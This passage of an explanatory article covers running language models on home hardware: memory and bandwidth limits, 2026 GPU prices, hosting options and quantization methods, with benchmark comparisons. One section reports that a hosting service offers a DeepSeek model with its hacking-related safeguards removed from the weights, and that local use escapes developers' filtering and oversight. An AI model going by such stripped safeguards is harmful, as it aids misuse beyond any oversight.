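# Running capable neural networks on consumer hardware: how models are compressed, what efficiency can replace, and what local use means for safety

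## What it takes to run a neural network on your own machine

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, called weights or parameters, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights or more. They read and write text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. Training sets the weights, and for the strongest models it takes a data centre. Inference means running the trained network on an input to get an output, which leaves the weights unchanged.

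Most people use neural networks through apps that send their text to a company's servers and return an answer. But some developers publish their models' weights as files, and some of those files are small enough to run on a gaming PC, a laptop or a phone. People often confuse open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with local models, which run on hardware the user owns. Many open-weight models are far too large to run on home hardware.

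Whether you can run a downloaded model on your own machine depends mostly on memory. You need enough to hold the model's weights, and its speed determines how quickly the model generates text. The processor's arithmetic speed matters less than you might expect.

### Whether the model fits

A computer stores each weight in some number of bits, and eight bits make a byte, so:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

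A popular size for models run at home is 27 billion weights (27B). Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a 27B model takes up 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB. That is too large for the gaming cards enthusiasts buy for this purpose, which have 24 GB of memory (Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090) or 32 GB (the newer RTX 5090). Quantization can store the same weights in about 4.5 bits each, which reduces the size to 27 × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 15.2 GB, so the model fits on all three cards.

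The memory has to be larger than the model file, because it also holds the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that grows with the length of the text. Kyle Hessling, an independent tester, ran a 27B model from a 19 GB file on an RTX 5090, with space set aside for about 65,000 tokens of text. This used 22.1 GB in all, which would just about fit on a 24 GB card. The weights of the smaller 15.2 GB version fit on a 16 GB card, but leave almost no room for anything else.

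Model files also tend to be larger than their labels suggest. The four-bit version of Qwen 3.8 27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, is about 17 GB according to Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*. That works out to about 5 bits per weight, not 4. Some of the excess comes from the scaling factors stored with the weights, and such files usually keep a few sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. File size is therefore a better guide than the label to whether a model will fit.

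A model too large for the graphics card's memory can still run if the software keeps some or all of the weights in the computer's main memory. The PC that Tom's Hardware used for its tests had 64 GB of main memory, enough for the full 54 GB of weights. However, the model then takes longer to produce each word.

### How fast it writes

A language model writes one token at a time. To produce the next token, the processor fetches each weight from memory, does a multiplication and an addition with it, and moves on to the next weight. Then it starts again from the beginning for the token after that, because a processor's own on-chip storage is far too small to keep billions of weights between one token and the next. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, point out that this leaves the arithmetic units idle for much of the time, waiting for data. It follows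 that there is a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Bandwidth here means how many bytes a second the chip can read from its memory. The bytes read are the weights in use plus the KV cache. (Some designs, known as mixtures of experts, use only a small part of their weights for each token. For an ordinary "dense" model it is all of them.)

TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition* lists a 512-bit memory connection that runs at 28 gigabits a second on each line. Multiplying the two and dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives a bandwidth of 1,792 GB/s. Reading 15.2 GB at that rate takes about 8.5 milliseconds, so the 27B model can write at most 118 tokens a second. The main memory of that test PC can deliver about 83 GB/s at best, so the same model stored there at 16 bits can write only about one and a half tokens a second, which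 is too slow to be of much practical use.

Faster arithmetic would not help a model write faster for a single user. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (Singh, Pflueger and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, can do 312 trillion operations a second and has a memory bandwidth of 2 TB/s. It can therefore do 156 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. Writing for a single user at 16 bits needs only about one operation per byte, so more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity goes unused.

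Actual machines fall somewhat short of the ceiling, by an amount that depends on the software. *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026) describes tests of an inference program called Grout. Running a 4B model at 16 bits on an RTX 5090, Grout generated about 155 tokens a second over long answers, 75% of what the card's bandwidth allows. On a B200, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, a 32B model reached 80 tokens a second, or 67%. Two other widely used programs came within a few per cent of those speeds, so the shortfall is probably not specific to Grout.

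Compressed weights add a complication because the chip has to unpack them before it can use them. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed a model with 15.2 GB of 16-bit weights on Nvidia's L4, a modest data-centre chip with 300 GB/s of bandwidth. That bandwidth allowed at most one token every 51 milliseconds, and the chip reached 82% of that speed. Cutting the weights to 4 bits should have lowered the minimum to about 13 milliseconds per token. The first set of low-level routines, written with an older generation of chips in mind, failed to deliver much of that gain. A second set, tuned for the L4's generation, took 17.4 milliseconds per token with the same number of bits.

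Hobbyist results on the gaming card look similar, if a little worse. With a 19 GB file the RTX 5090's ceiling is 94 tokens a second. Hessling averaged 55.3 over 19 runs, and 52.1 over ten runs in a separate test, *Qwen3.6-27B speed analysis*. These are one person's measurements on one machine, but they sit plausibly below the laboratory figures. Going by all of these results, a 15 GB model on an RTX 5090 should write somewhere between 65 and 95 tokens a second. (The ceiling itself has a loophole. Software can guess several tokens ahead and check them all in a single pass over the weights, and when the guesses are good the model writes faster than the formula allows.)

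A recent high-end phone typically has a 64-bit memory connection that runs at 9.6 gigabits a second on each line, or about 77 GB/s in total. That is some 23 times slower than the gaming card's memory. An 8B model at 4 bits has 4 GB of weights, so the phone can generate at most about 19 tokens a second. It keeps up with the card only because its model is so much smaller. Energy is also a constraint because phones run on batteries, and by Patel and Singh's figures, fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes roughly a thousand times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it.

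Nineteen tokens a second is still faster than most people read, so it is fine for chat. It is less suitable for an agent, a model that works through a task by itself and may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and code that nobody reads. Hessling's 19 runs, which included design and coding tasks, averaged almost 5,000 tokens each. Generating that many tokens took a minute and a half on the RTX 5090 and would take over four minutes at the phone's speed.

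Reading a prompt is much quicker than writing an answer. All the tokens of a prompt can go through the network together, so each weight is fetched once and used for thousands of tokens, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In the tests for *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU*, the RTX 5090 read a prompt of 8,192 tokens in about a third of a second, or roughly 26,000 tokens a second, compared with 155 when writing with the same model. The same effect explains much of the economics of data centres. A company that serves a hundred users at once can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them, though it must still read each user's KV cache separately. A home user with one conversation open has to fetch each weight for that conversation alone.

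### Four tiers of hardware and what they cost

The relevant machines fall into four tiers. The last column gives the theoretical ceiling for one user running the 27B model at 4.5 bits.

| Hardware | Memory | Bandwidth | Ceiling for the 15 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | about 8 to 16 GB, shared with the system and other apps | about 77 GB/s | too large to be practical |
| Laptop or small desktop with shared memory | up to about 128 GB | about 270 to 550 GB/s | 18 to 36 tokens/s |
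| One gaming card | 24 or 32 GB | about 1 to 1.8 TB/s | 65 to 118 tokens/s |
| Data-centre server | about 180 GB per B200 chip, often eight chips | about 7.7 TB/s per chip | about 500 tokens/s from one chip |

An ordinary gaming PC has two separate pools of memory, a large, slow one for the main processor and a small, fast one on the graphics card. Apple's recent Macs and some newer machines from Nvidia and AMD have shared memory, a single pool that both kinds of processor use. Tom's Hardware tested three such desktops (Nvidia's DGX Spark, Apple's Mac Studio and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo), and laptops with the same design are on sale. Shared-memory machines can hold models too large for any single gaming card, but they generate text more slowly. Mixtures of experts suit them well because these models need a lot of memory, but the computer reads only a small part of it for each token.

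The best gaming card has close to the memory bandwidth of the A100, which was widely used in data centres a few years ago, but home machines still can't match a data centre's memory capacity. A model with a trillion weights, about the size that Patel and Singh give for the largest current systems, takes 563 GB at 4.5 bits per weight. Holding the weights alone requires four B200 chips or eighteen RTX 5090s. Such a model can be open-weight and still be impractical to run at home.

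Home hardware also became much more expensive during 2026. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency analysis of a shortage in high-bandwidth memory, the type that AI chips use. The shortage began in 2025, and the agency expects it to last at least until the end of 2027. Gaming cards use a different type of memory, but they compete with AI chips for factory capacity, which has pushed up their prices. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at $1,999. By the start of September 2026 it sold for around $5,000, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026). In mid-October it was missing from Nvidia's own store and selling for $8,500 on Amazon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly insists the RTX 5090 isn't dead despite severe shortages*. An Nvidia executive reportedly said that the card was still in production but in limited supply.

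TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) is better evidence about the market than one Amazon listing, because it surveys ten countries and counts only the cheapest card in stock in each. Graphics cards in the survey cost 35% more than three months earlier. The next model down, the 16 GB RTX 5080, launched at $999 and had reached $2,000 by the end of October (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*). Reports from suppliers pointed to further rises of up to about $500 in November (Leong, 2026, *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*).

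Between gaming cards and servers are workstation cards such as Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which has 96 GB of memory, enough to hold the 27B model at the full 16 bits. Its price rose from roughly $8,000 to $13,250, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250*. At the new price it costs $138 per gigabyte, less than the $156 per gigabyte of an RTX 5090 at $5,000. At either rate, the 39 GB that quantization saves on a 27B model is worth more than $5,000. The shortage makes local models more expensive to run and every method of shrinking them more valuable.

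### Four ways of using a model

The most common way to use a model is through its developer's service rather than on the user's own machine. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner controls, and the user sends text and gets text back. Closed models such as Claude and the GPT series are available only this way.

Open-weight models give people more choice, because any company can download one and host it. *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models* (Lee, 2026) describes one such host, Maple AI, whose Pro plan costs $20 a month. Its models include Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models. Maple runs them inside a sealed-off part of the processor, which Lee says prevents the company from reading its customers' conversations. Maple also offers a version of a DeepSeek model with the safeguards on hacking-related requests removed from the weights.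 DeepSeek trained the original model but is not involved in those conversations.

A more technical user can rent bare data-centre chips by the hour and load any weights they like. The rental company can cut a customer off, but it does not ordinarily look at what the model writes. Users who run a model on their own hardware need not involve any other company after the download, and the model works without an internet connection.

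Running a model at home seldom saves money. A $5,000 graphics card costs as much as 250 months of the $20 plan that Lee describes, before electricity, and the plan includes models too large for the card. Local use compares somewhat better for people who already own the card for games and for heavy users who would reach a subscription's limits. People who run models locally mostly do so for other reasons, such as privacy, working offline, or the pleasure of tinkering, and some want a model that nobody can supervise.

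The available safeguards depend on which of these four arrangements a person is using. On its own service, a developer can check who is asking, filter requests and answers, keep logs, ban an account, or withdraw the model. It loses those powers as soon as somebody else hosts the weights, even if the model is so large that it never leaves a data centre. A company that hosts the model or rents out the hardware may still have some of these powers, but may not use them. Nobody has them when the model runs on the user's own machine, so any remaining safeguards must be in the weights, which the user can change.

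## Quantization, or storing weights in fewer bits

Quantization, or storing each weight in fewer bits, is the most direct way to fit a model on a home machine and make it generate text faster there. It replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits, so almost every weight changes slightly. Quantization methods differ mainly in how they stop those changes from adding up to a noticeably worse model.

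### Rounding to a grid

The basic procedure handles a group of weights together. Take the eight weights 0.12, −0.40, 0.33, 0.07, −0.21, 0.70, −0.04 and 0.28, and quantize them to 4 bits:

1. Choose a scale, which is the spacing between neighbouring values on the grid. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, give a common rule: divide the largest weight, ignoring its sign, by 2^(N−1) − 1, where N is the number of bits. At 4 bits the divisor is 7, so the scale is 0.70 ÷ 7 = 0.1.
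2. Divide every weight by the scale.
3. Round each result to the nearest whole number.
4. Store the whole numbers in 4 bits each, and store the scale once for the group.
5. When the model runs, multiply each whole number by the scale to get an approximate weight back.

| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.21 | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 0.1 | 1.2 | −4.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | −2.1 | 7.0 | −0.4 | 2.8 |
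| Stored integer | 1 | −4 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Recovered weight | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

No error can be larger than half the spacing, or 0.05 in this example. The largest is 0.04, for the weight of −0.04, which rounds to zero. According to a standard approximation in *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026), each extra bit roughly halves the spacing and cuts the average squared error to about a quarter. Removing a bit roughly quadruples that error, so each bit removed adds more error than the one before.

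Some formats also store an offset, so that the grid runs from the group's smallest weight to its largest instead of being symmetrical around zero. In the example, spreading 16 values from −0.40 to 0.70 reduces the spacing from 0.1 to about 0.073, but each group then needs a second stored number.

The program reads the small integers from memory, multiplies them back into 16-bit numbers on the chip, and then multiplies those by the activations, the intermediate values that pass from one layer of the network to the next. Most methods for home use leave the activations at 16 bits. Weights make up nearly all of the data the chip reads when generating text for one user, so shrinking the activations as well would gain little.

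### Outliers and group scales

If the 0.70 in the example were 7.0 instead, the scale would be 7.0 ÷ 7 = 1.0, and the other seven weights would all round to zero because each is smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. The group would use the same amount of memory but lose the values of those seven weights.

Outliers are the main obstacle to quantizing at 4 bits and below. In *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, Jokar (2026) explains that the error depends on how far the largest value in a group exceeds the typical one. Activations in language models contain a few extremely large values. Weights also have outliers, but they are less extreme.

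The simplest remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale. Suppose we split the eight weights into two groups of four. The largest weight in the first group has a magnitude of 0.40, so the scale is about 0.057, and the four weights are recovered as 0.11, −0.40, 0.34 and 0.06. The 7.0 in the second group no longer affects them, but it still makes the other three weights in its own group round to zero.

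Scales take up space as well. If each one is a 16-bit number, then at 4 bits:

bits per weight = 4 + 16 ÷ group size

Groups of four would need 8 bits per weight, twice the nominal 4. Groups of 32 need 4.5 bits, which gives the 15.2 GB size for a 27B model, and groups of 128 need 4.125. An outlier in a group of 32 can reduce the precision of at most 31 other weights out of billions. The overhead of storing scales matters more at lower precision. Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024) note in *QuIP#* that even one scale per 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, which is a lot for a method that aims at 2 bits.

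### Rounding with the inputs in mind

Plain rounding makes each weight as accurate as it can be on the grid. But errors in the weights only matter through the output of the layer, where they can cancel out or reinforce each other. Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, therefore looked for the quantized weights that change each layer's output the least:

minimise ‖WX − ŴX‖²

W is the layer's original weight matrix, Ŵ is the quantized version, and X contains the layer's inputs when the model processes sample text, called calibration data.

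GPTQ rounds weights one at a time, and after each one it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. Take 0.07 and −0.04 from the example, and suppose that their inputs are always equal. Then only the sum of the two weights, 0.03, affects the output. Plain rounding turns them into 0.1 and 0, so the sum is off by 0.07. GPTQ also rounds 0.07 up to 0.1, but it then subtracts the extra 0.03 from the second weight, which becomes −0.07 and rounds to −0.1. The sum is now 0, which is off by only 0.03, even though the second weight is further from its original value than under plain rounding.

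Real inputs are only partly correlated, so GPTQ passes on only part of each error. If quant(w) is the rounded value of weight w, number q in its row, the adjustment to the remaining weights is:

δ = −(w − quant(w)) ÷ [H⁻¹]qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

Here H = 2XXᵀ, a matrix that records how strongly the layer's inputs vary together.

An earlier method used the same adjustment, but it took about an hour on an image-recognition network with only 25 million weights. At each step, it rounded the weight that would do the least damage, so every row of the matrix needed its own sequence of calculations. Frantar and colleagues found that the order made little difference in large layers. GPTQ can therefore use one order for all rows and share most of the calculations between them, so it can quantize a model with 175 billion weights in about four hours on a single A100.

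AWQ relies on the observation that a small fraction of the weights matter far more than the rest. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AWQ* on OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, by measuring perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts a sample of text (lower is better). Plain rounding from 16 bits to 3 raised perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. They then left 1% of the channels at 16 bits, where a channel is the set of weights that multiply the same input value. Choosing the channels with the largest weights only lowered perplexity to 22.37, while choosing those with the largest activations (input values) lowered it to 11.39, almost back to the original. This makes sense because the layer multiplies any error in a weight by that weight's input.

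Mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for the hardware, so AWQ instead protects the important channels by multiplying their weights by some factor before rounding and dividing the corresponding inputs by the same factor. If the −0.04 in the example is an important weight, doubling it gives −0.08, which rounds to −0.1. With its input halved, it acts like a weight of −0.05, so the error is 0.01 instead of 0.04. As long as the scaled-up weight is not the largest in its group, the grid stays the same and the other weights round as before.

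Scaling up the important 1% of weights helps only up to a point. In the OPT-6.7B test, doubling them brought perplexity down to 11.92, but quadrupling them gave a slightly worse 12.36. At that factor, they stretched the grid about a fifth of the time, which made rounding less accurate for the other weights. AWQ therefore tries a range of factors for each layer and keeps the one that changes the output least.

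Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its calibration text too closely and do worse on other kinds of text, whereas AWQ takes only the average size of each activation from the calibration text. Both methods remain in use, and according to Jokar, the quantization toolkits from Nvidia and from vLLM, a widely used server program, include both.

### Spreading outliers out

Rotation removes outliers before rounding. A layer's output consists of dot products between weight and input vectors, and applying the same rotation to both leaves their dot product unchanged. But the individual numbers change, and a good rotation spreads a single large value over many positions.

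A common choice is the Hadamard rotation, which for eight numbers adds and subtracts them in eight different patterns and divides the results by √8. Applied to the example with the 7.0 in it, it gives 2.53, −2.39, 2.08, −2.34, −2.44, 2.94, −2.56 and 2.53. None of these is an outlier, and the scale at 4 bits is now 0.42 instead of 1.0. The table shows what the weights look like after rounding and rotating back:

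| Original weight | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.33 | 0.07 | −0.21 | 7.0 | −0.04 | 0.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounding after a rotation | 0 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 | 7.12 | 0 | 0.30 |

The outlier is slightly off, but its four largest neighbours have survived. The total squared error falls from 0.41 to 0.06.

A real program would leave the weights rotated and rotate the inputs to match. Doing this for every token would add work, but *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of it by building the rotation into the weights in advance. Each layer's outputs are then already rotated to match the next layer's weights, so the program performs only a few rotations while the model runs. *QuaRot* uses this to store weights, activations and the KV cache all at 4 bits.

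Some rotations work much better than others. Liu and colleagues tried 100 random rotations on the 7B version of Llama 2, with both weights and activations at 4 bits, and the best beat the worst by 13 percentage points in average accuracy on reasoning questions. Even among random Hadamard rotations, the gap was as large as 6 points. Their method, SpinQuant, trains the rotation on a few hundred text samples without training the weights. This takes about half an hour for an 8B model.

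It is less clear how much of this helps home users. Rotations matter most when the activations are also quantized to 4 bits, but home users mostly quantize only the weights. Jokar concludes that for weights alone, a rotation adds little to good scaling and GPTQ-style rounding at 4 bits but becomes useful at 3 bits and below.

### Storing weights as entries in a table

At 2 bits, plain rounding leaves each weight only four possible values. Codebook methods represent weights more accurately in the same space by replacing each group of weights with the number of an entry in a table. Tseng and colleagues use one 16-bit entry number for every eight weights, which is still 2 bits per weight.

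Both approaches allow 65,536 combinations of eight weights, but they arrange them differently. Plain rounding spaces the combinations evenly through an eight-dimensional cube. Many of them lie near its corners, where several weights would have to be large at once. QuIP# first rotates the weights so that they roughly follow a bell curve, which makes such combinations rare. It can then put its table entries where the weights are, in a ball around zero. To arrange the entries, it uses a pattern of points called the E8 lattice, which gives the densest possible packing of equal spheres in eight dimensions. The full table would be too big for a graphics chip's fastest memory, but the lattice is so symmetrical that the program can store 256 entries and work out the rest from them.

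*Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) introduces AQLM, which instead learns its tables from the model and needs no rotation. It represents each group of weights as the sum of one entry from each of several tables. With two tables of 256 entries and groups of eight weights, each group needs two 8-bit entry numbers, or 2 bits per weight again. AQLM alternates between choosing the best entries for each group and improving the tables. Like GPTQ, it aims to keep the layer's output close to the original.

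These methods are worth using mainly below 4 bits. In a comparison by Tseng and colleagues that Jokar reprints, the 7B version of Llama 2 has a perplexity of 5.47 at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it scores 5.56 with QuIP# and 6.15 with AWQ. At 3 bits, it scores 5.79 with QuIP# and 24.0 with AWQ. The gap is probably exaggerated, since AWQ ran without small group scales. Still, QuIP# scores 6.66 at 2 bits, much better than AWQ at 3 bits. Looking up entries also takes time. The first version of the QuIP# software used just over half of an RTX 4090's memory bandwidth, a smaller share than good programs use with 16-bit weights.

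### Training with the rounding included

These methods all start with a finished model, whereas quantization-aware training lets the model adapt to the rounding while it is still learning. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of the weights. At each step, it makes a rounded version of this copy, runs that version on some text, and uses the mistakes to correct the high-precision copy. Tiny corrections can therefore accumulate until a weight rounds to the next value on the grid.

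Rounding complicates training, which relies on slopes that show how the error would change if a weight moved slightly. A rounding function is flat except where it jumps, so its slope is either zero or undefined. The usual workaround is to treat rounding as if it had no effect when calculating the slopes. This is technically wrong but works well enough in practice.

However, this sort of training takes a lot of compute. Tseng and colleagues report that one such method, LLM-QAT, needed 960 GPU-hours just to generate its training data, while QuIP# could quantize a 70B model in a few hours on a server with eight GPUs. Hobbyists can seldom afford the training, but it adds only modestly to the much larger sum a developer already spends on the model itself.

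Some developers now release models already stored at about 4 bits per weight. Jokar describes three, all mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of weights called experts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stores its experts in a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, after quantization-aware training, stores its experts as 4-bit integers in groups of 32. A 2026 release from DeepSeek stores its experts at 4 bits and most of its other weights at 8 bits. Experts are a good target for quantization because they hold most of the weights and have few outliers. OpenAI and Moonshot both left more sensitive parts, such as the router and the attention layers, at higher precision.

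None of the three relies on rotations for its 4-bit weights, which suggests that training can do the same job. Meta released one model in two 4-bit versions that point the same way. One used SpinQuant's rotations followed by GPTQ, and the other used training with no rotation. (The substitution is not complete, since DeepSeek still rotates one set of 4-bit activations that it also trained with rounding.)

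Home users have less room to shrink a model published at 4 bits, because its developer has already made most of the possible savings. For example, gpt-oss-120b's 120 billion weights take up about 64 GB at MXFP4's 4.25 bits per weight, so the model suits a desktop with a large shared memory better than a single gaming card.

### Four-bit floating-point formats

MXFP4 and its rival NVFP4 use an uneven grid. Apart from the sign, a 4-bit floating-point number can be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, so the values are closer together near zero, where most weights are. With a scale of 0.125, the 0.12 and 0.07 in the original example come back more accurately than before, as 0.125 and 0.0625, but the 0.70 comes back less accurately, as 0.75.

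Both formats store an 8-bit scale for each block of weights, but they differ in block size and in the values the scale can take. MXFP4 has one scale for every 32 weights, which comes to 4 + 8 ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits per weight, and the scale must be a power of two. NVFP4 has one for every 16 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight, plus a single scale for the whole matrix that adds almost nothing. Its block scales can also take values between powers of two. In the example, the ideal scale is 0.70 ÷ 6, or about 0.117. NVFP4 can come very close to that, whereas MXFP4 has to use 0.125.

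These formats exist largely because of hardware. Jokar reports that Nvidia's A100 could multiply 4-bit integers directly, that the next generation of data-centre chips dropped this ability, and that the current Blackwell generation handles 4-bit floating-point numbers and applies their scales as it multiplies. Hardware support for 4-bit floating point speeds up servers and the processing of long prompts. It does much less for a single user waiting for an answer, because weights stored at 4.5 bits each take the same time to read from memory in any format.

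The new formats also cast doubt on some older advice. Jokar reports that with MXFP4, applying a rotation across a whole layer can badly damage a model, while applying one within each block of 32 values helps. Jokar does not explain why.

### Ternary networks

The most extreme designs in current use restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1. Storing one of three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. These designs also need almost no multiplication, since the chip only has to add, subtract or skip each input.

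BitNet, from researchers at Microsoft, is the best-known example. Its scale is the average size of the weights in a matrix instead of the largest. The training program divides each weight by that average and rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and 1. In the original example the average is 0.27, and the eight weights become 0, −1, 1, 0, −1, 1, 0 and 1. The weight of 0.70 becomes 0.27 when scaled back, a far larger error than at 4 bits. An ordinary model would stop working if its weights were rounded this coarsely, so BitNet models train with ternary weights from the start, while the training program keeps a high-precision copy, as in other quantization-aware training.

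Ternary weights could save a lot of storage. Five of them fit into 8 bits, because they have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and 8 bits can represent 256 values. At 1.6 bits per weight, a 27B model would take up 5.4 GB. But somebody has to train such a model from scratch, so home users can't simply convert an existing one.

*On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) argues that 1.58 bits per weight, or three possible values, is as low as quantization can go. The paper proves that sufficiently deep networks with more than one bit per weight can approximate any continuous function, and that networks with one-bit weights cannot approximate some functions. But the second proof assumes that the weights are 0 or 1, so the network can never subtract. It does not rule out one-bit weights of −1 and 1. Such theorems also don't show how well a ternary (three-value)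 network of practical size will perform.

### What home users actually download

Most people who run quantized models at home use fairly plain rounding. Their files are typically in GGUF, the format of the free program llama.cpp. Kurt describes how volunteers developed its quantization types largely through discussion and testing on GitHub rather than through academic papers.

One of the oldest types, Q4_0, is almost identical to the worked example. It uses groups of 32 weights, one scale per group, and integers from −8 to 7. The newer "K-quants" arrange weights in blocks of 256 and divide each block into smaller groups with their own scales. The scales are often quantized too, so more of them fit in the same space.

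The popular Q4_K_M format uses more bits for some parts of the network than for others. Mintlify, which hosts a copy of the llama.cpp documentation, lists its average as about 4.89 bits per weight. That is higher than Kurt's estimate of 4.5, but it fits the listed file sizes of 4.9 GB for an 8B model and 43.1 GB for a 70B one. The bit count in the name is even less accurate for smaller files. Kurt's "3-bit" Q3_K_M file was 75% smaller than the 16-bit original, which works out to about 4 bits per weight.

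Whoever makes the file can improve it with calibration data. The program runs sample text through the model and produces an "importance matrix", which it then uses to decide where accuracy matters most. This is close in spirit to AWQ, and Qwen's documentation explains how to apply AWQ's own scales as well. The README for llama.cpp recommends an importance matrix for keeping the loss of accuracy down. An ordinary K-quant file still does not use GPTQ's step-by-step corrections, rotated weights or an E8 codebook. (llama.cpp does now rotate the KV cache by default on most models when a user chooses to quantize it.)

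Research in 2026 has concentrated on 2 and 3 bits, where plain rounding fails. In *D²Quant*, Yan, Bao and colleagues (2026) give the last matrix in each feed-forward block a second set of scales because it is unusually sensitive to rounding. They then merge these scales into the preceding matrix without adding overhead. They also found that rounding the attention weights shifts later activations in a consistent direction, so they measure this shift on sample text and add a constant to cancel it. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B averaged 57.2% on seven tests with their method, compared with 54.1% with the best earlier method.

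*GSQ* (2026) may matter sooner to home users because it needs no new file format. It optimises the values stored in existing public GGUF files at 2 and 3 bits. The optimised versions of Qwen3-8B scored higher than the originals on mathematics and science questions, and they run in the same software.

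## How much ability quantization costs

At 8 bits per weight, a well-quantized language model performs almost exactly like the original. At 4 bits it usually keeps 96% or more of its score, and somewhere below 3.5 bits the losses start to grow quickly. There are some large exceptions, many of which depend more on the method or the model than on the number of bits.

### Eight bits and four bits

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, ran over 500,000 evaluations on three sizes of Llama 3.1, an open-weight family from Meta. (BF16 is a common 16-bit format.) They tested two 8-bit formats, which round both weights and activations, and one 4-bit format, which rounds only the weights. The 4-bit versions used GPTQ with one scale for every 128 weights, or about 4.1 bits per weight. The table shows how much of its 16-bit score each model kept at 4 bits:

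| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier academic questions | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Harder academic questions | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.9% |
| Open-ended chat | 93.0% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
| Writing code | 97.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Long texts | 97.9% | 98.7% | not tested |

Differences of about a point mean little here. The 8B model scored 101.2% of its original result on the harder academic questions in an 8-bit floating-point format, and rounding is unlikely to have improved the model. The 93.0% for chat reflects a fall in the model's win rate from 25.8% to 24.0%, which is within the margin of error. Still, the 8B model kept less of its score than the 70B model in every row, and home users mostly run small models.

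### When the method matters more than the number of bits

Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, had much stranger results. They gave models the full records of 183 patients who had been screened, examined or treated for breast cancer, written mostly in Finnish, and asked 1,664 questions that an oncologist had already answered. Here is the accuracy of six of their models at each precision:

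| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95.3% | 65.1% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.9% | 61.4% | 84.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.8% | 11.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.1% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.7% | 92.6% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1% | 91.5% | 85.3% |

Precision alone should not make a model do far worse at 8 bits than at 4. A program that only searched each record for the possible answers scored 45.4%, so a model that scores 11.2% has probably stopped giving usable answers. The drop affected five of the six Llama-based models in the study, while every model from another family stayed within a percentage point of its 16-bit score.

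Saukkoriipi and colleagues do not identify the cause, but rounding the activations is a plausible one. They used the free library bitsandbytes, whose 8-bit mode rounds most activations as well as the weights, while its 4-bit mode rounds only the weights. Kurtić and colleagues also found that an 8-bit integer format noticeably hurt Llama 3.1 70B. They fixed this with SmoothQuant, which makes the activations easier to round by making the weights somewhat harder to round.

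Results also depend on how the quantization is done. Lee and colleagues (2024) found a 10-point drop for Llama 3.1 405B in 8-bit integers, according to Kurtić and colleagues, whose own better-tuned version lost 0.7 points on the same tests. Kurtić's team also compared GPTQ with AWQ on the 8B model at 4 bits. The two were almost level on academic questions, but on chat and coding the original model averaged 53.7, GPTQ 52.3 and AWQ 49.4. This is weak evidence that GPTQ is the better method, because a member of the team helped invent it and they gave it a better way of choosing scales than the AWQ version had. The gap is stronger evidence that two versions of a model with the same number of bits can differ by several points.

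"Keeps 97% of its score" can sound better than it is. In the Finnish results, Llama 3.1 70B fell from 95.3% to 92.1%, so its error rate, which a hospital would care more about, rose by about two-thirds, from 4.7% to 7.9%.

### Below four bits

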